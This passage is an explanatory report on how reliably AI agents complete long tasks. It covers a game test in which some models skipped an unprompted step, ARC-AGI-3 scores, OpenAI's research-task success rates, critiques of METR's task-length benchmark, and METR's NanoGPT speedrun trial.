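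Nearly all the models recovered when the game signalled a problem. Every character that starved eventually found food, and every model that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site, although MiMo-V2.6-Pro first had 468 attempts rejected. The models did worse when nothing prompted them. The housing guide explains on one page how to build a house and how to fit a lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. After hundreds of actions, a counter on the building project reached 37 out of 37. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder then fitted a lock, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved on to other tasks without fitting one.

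Lin and colleagues suggest that the models focused on the counter and forgot the one step it didn't cover. But the models were told only to read the guide and play, so they may have chosen to leave the door unlocked. The test was also a single run, and a model that spent its time in dungeons had less time for building. Opus 5.5 came first overall without building anything. Every model ran in Claude Code, which may partly explain Astra's sixth place. On WeaveBench, GPT-5.5 did less than half as well in Claude Code as in OpenAI's own harness.

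The distinction between errors that produce a visible sign and omissions that don't is still plausible, and it would matter in the bookkeeper's shop. An agent has something to investigate when the totals don't match on Thursday, but it gets no such signal if it forgets to carry over a supplier's discount that appears in no total.

Agents have improved far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. In the ARC Prize Foundation's results, the best model scored 0.50 per cent around the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September, both on the foundation's standard harness for fair comparisons. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores, so the rise is evidence against Ruthenis's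 prediction that agents would fail outside the environments they trained in, although developers can prepare agents with published games of the same kind.

The harness made a large difference even here. With one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The games also test how quickly an agent can learn from what it sees, rather than whether it can remember a decision days later.

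### Agents in real research

OpenAI has published figures on how its agents do with the tasks its own researchers give them. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often they succeeded on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. But even in October they completed fewer than half of the tasks of two to four hours, whereas METR had estimated in February that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours half the time.

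Success rates also understate how much people helped the agents. According to Help Net Security's September description of an earlier OpenAI report, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Finishing a long task after a person has corrected its course doesn't show that an agent can pursue a goal for that long by itself.

Agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 35 per cent of tasks in launching them and 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers now delegate harder work,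 and overstate it if they have learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well.

Naam argues from these data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

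Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people with general skills, and somebody who knows the particular project may be up to ten times as fast. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, real tasks are three or four times shorter than the benchmark implies. Naam also finds that the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is compatible with the doubling of success on longer tasks, because if the curve of success against task length flattens, as it did with Opus 4.6, an agent can complete many more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

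METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and Lee points out that many jobs are none of these. In real workplaces, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and the goal may change along the way. In July 2026, METR tried a more open-ended test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, where success is a matter of degree. Volunteers in the speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and by March 2026 they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated a further 1 per cent improvement would take 16 hours of human work, or about 2,500 dollars. Six models then tried to beat the record, each with up to 10,000 dollars to spend per run.

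GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. The agents were better value than people only for small budgets, up to 3,300 dollars at most. The cost of the human work is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But the later models clearly outperformed the earlier ones on a problem where most human effort goes into ideas that fail.

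The November version of METR's analysis includes tasks with no automatic check. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links such results to training, because RL works best where a program can confirm success and is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. The bookkeeper's job has parts of both kinds. A program can check whether her totals agree, but nobody will know whether she chose sensible categories until the owner tries to use them.
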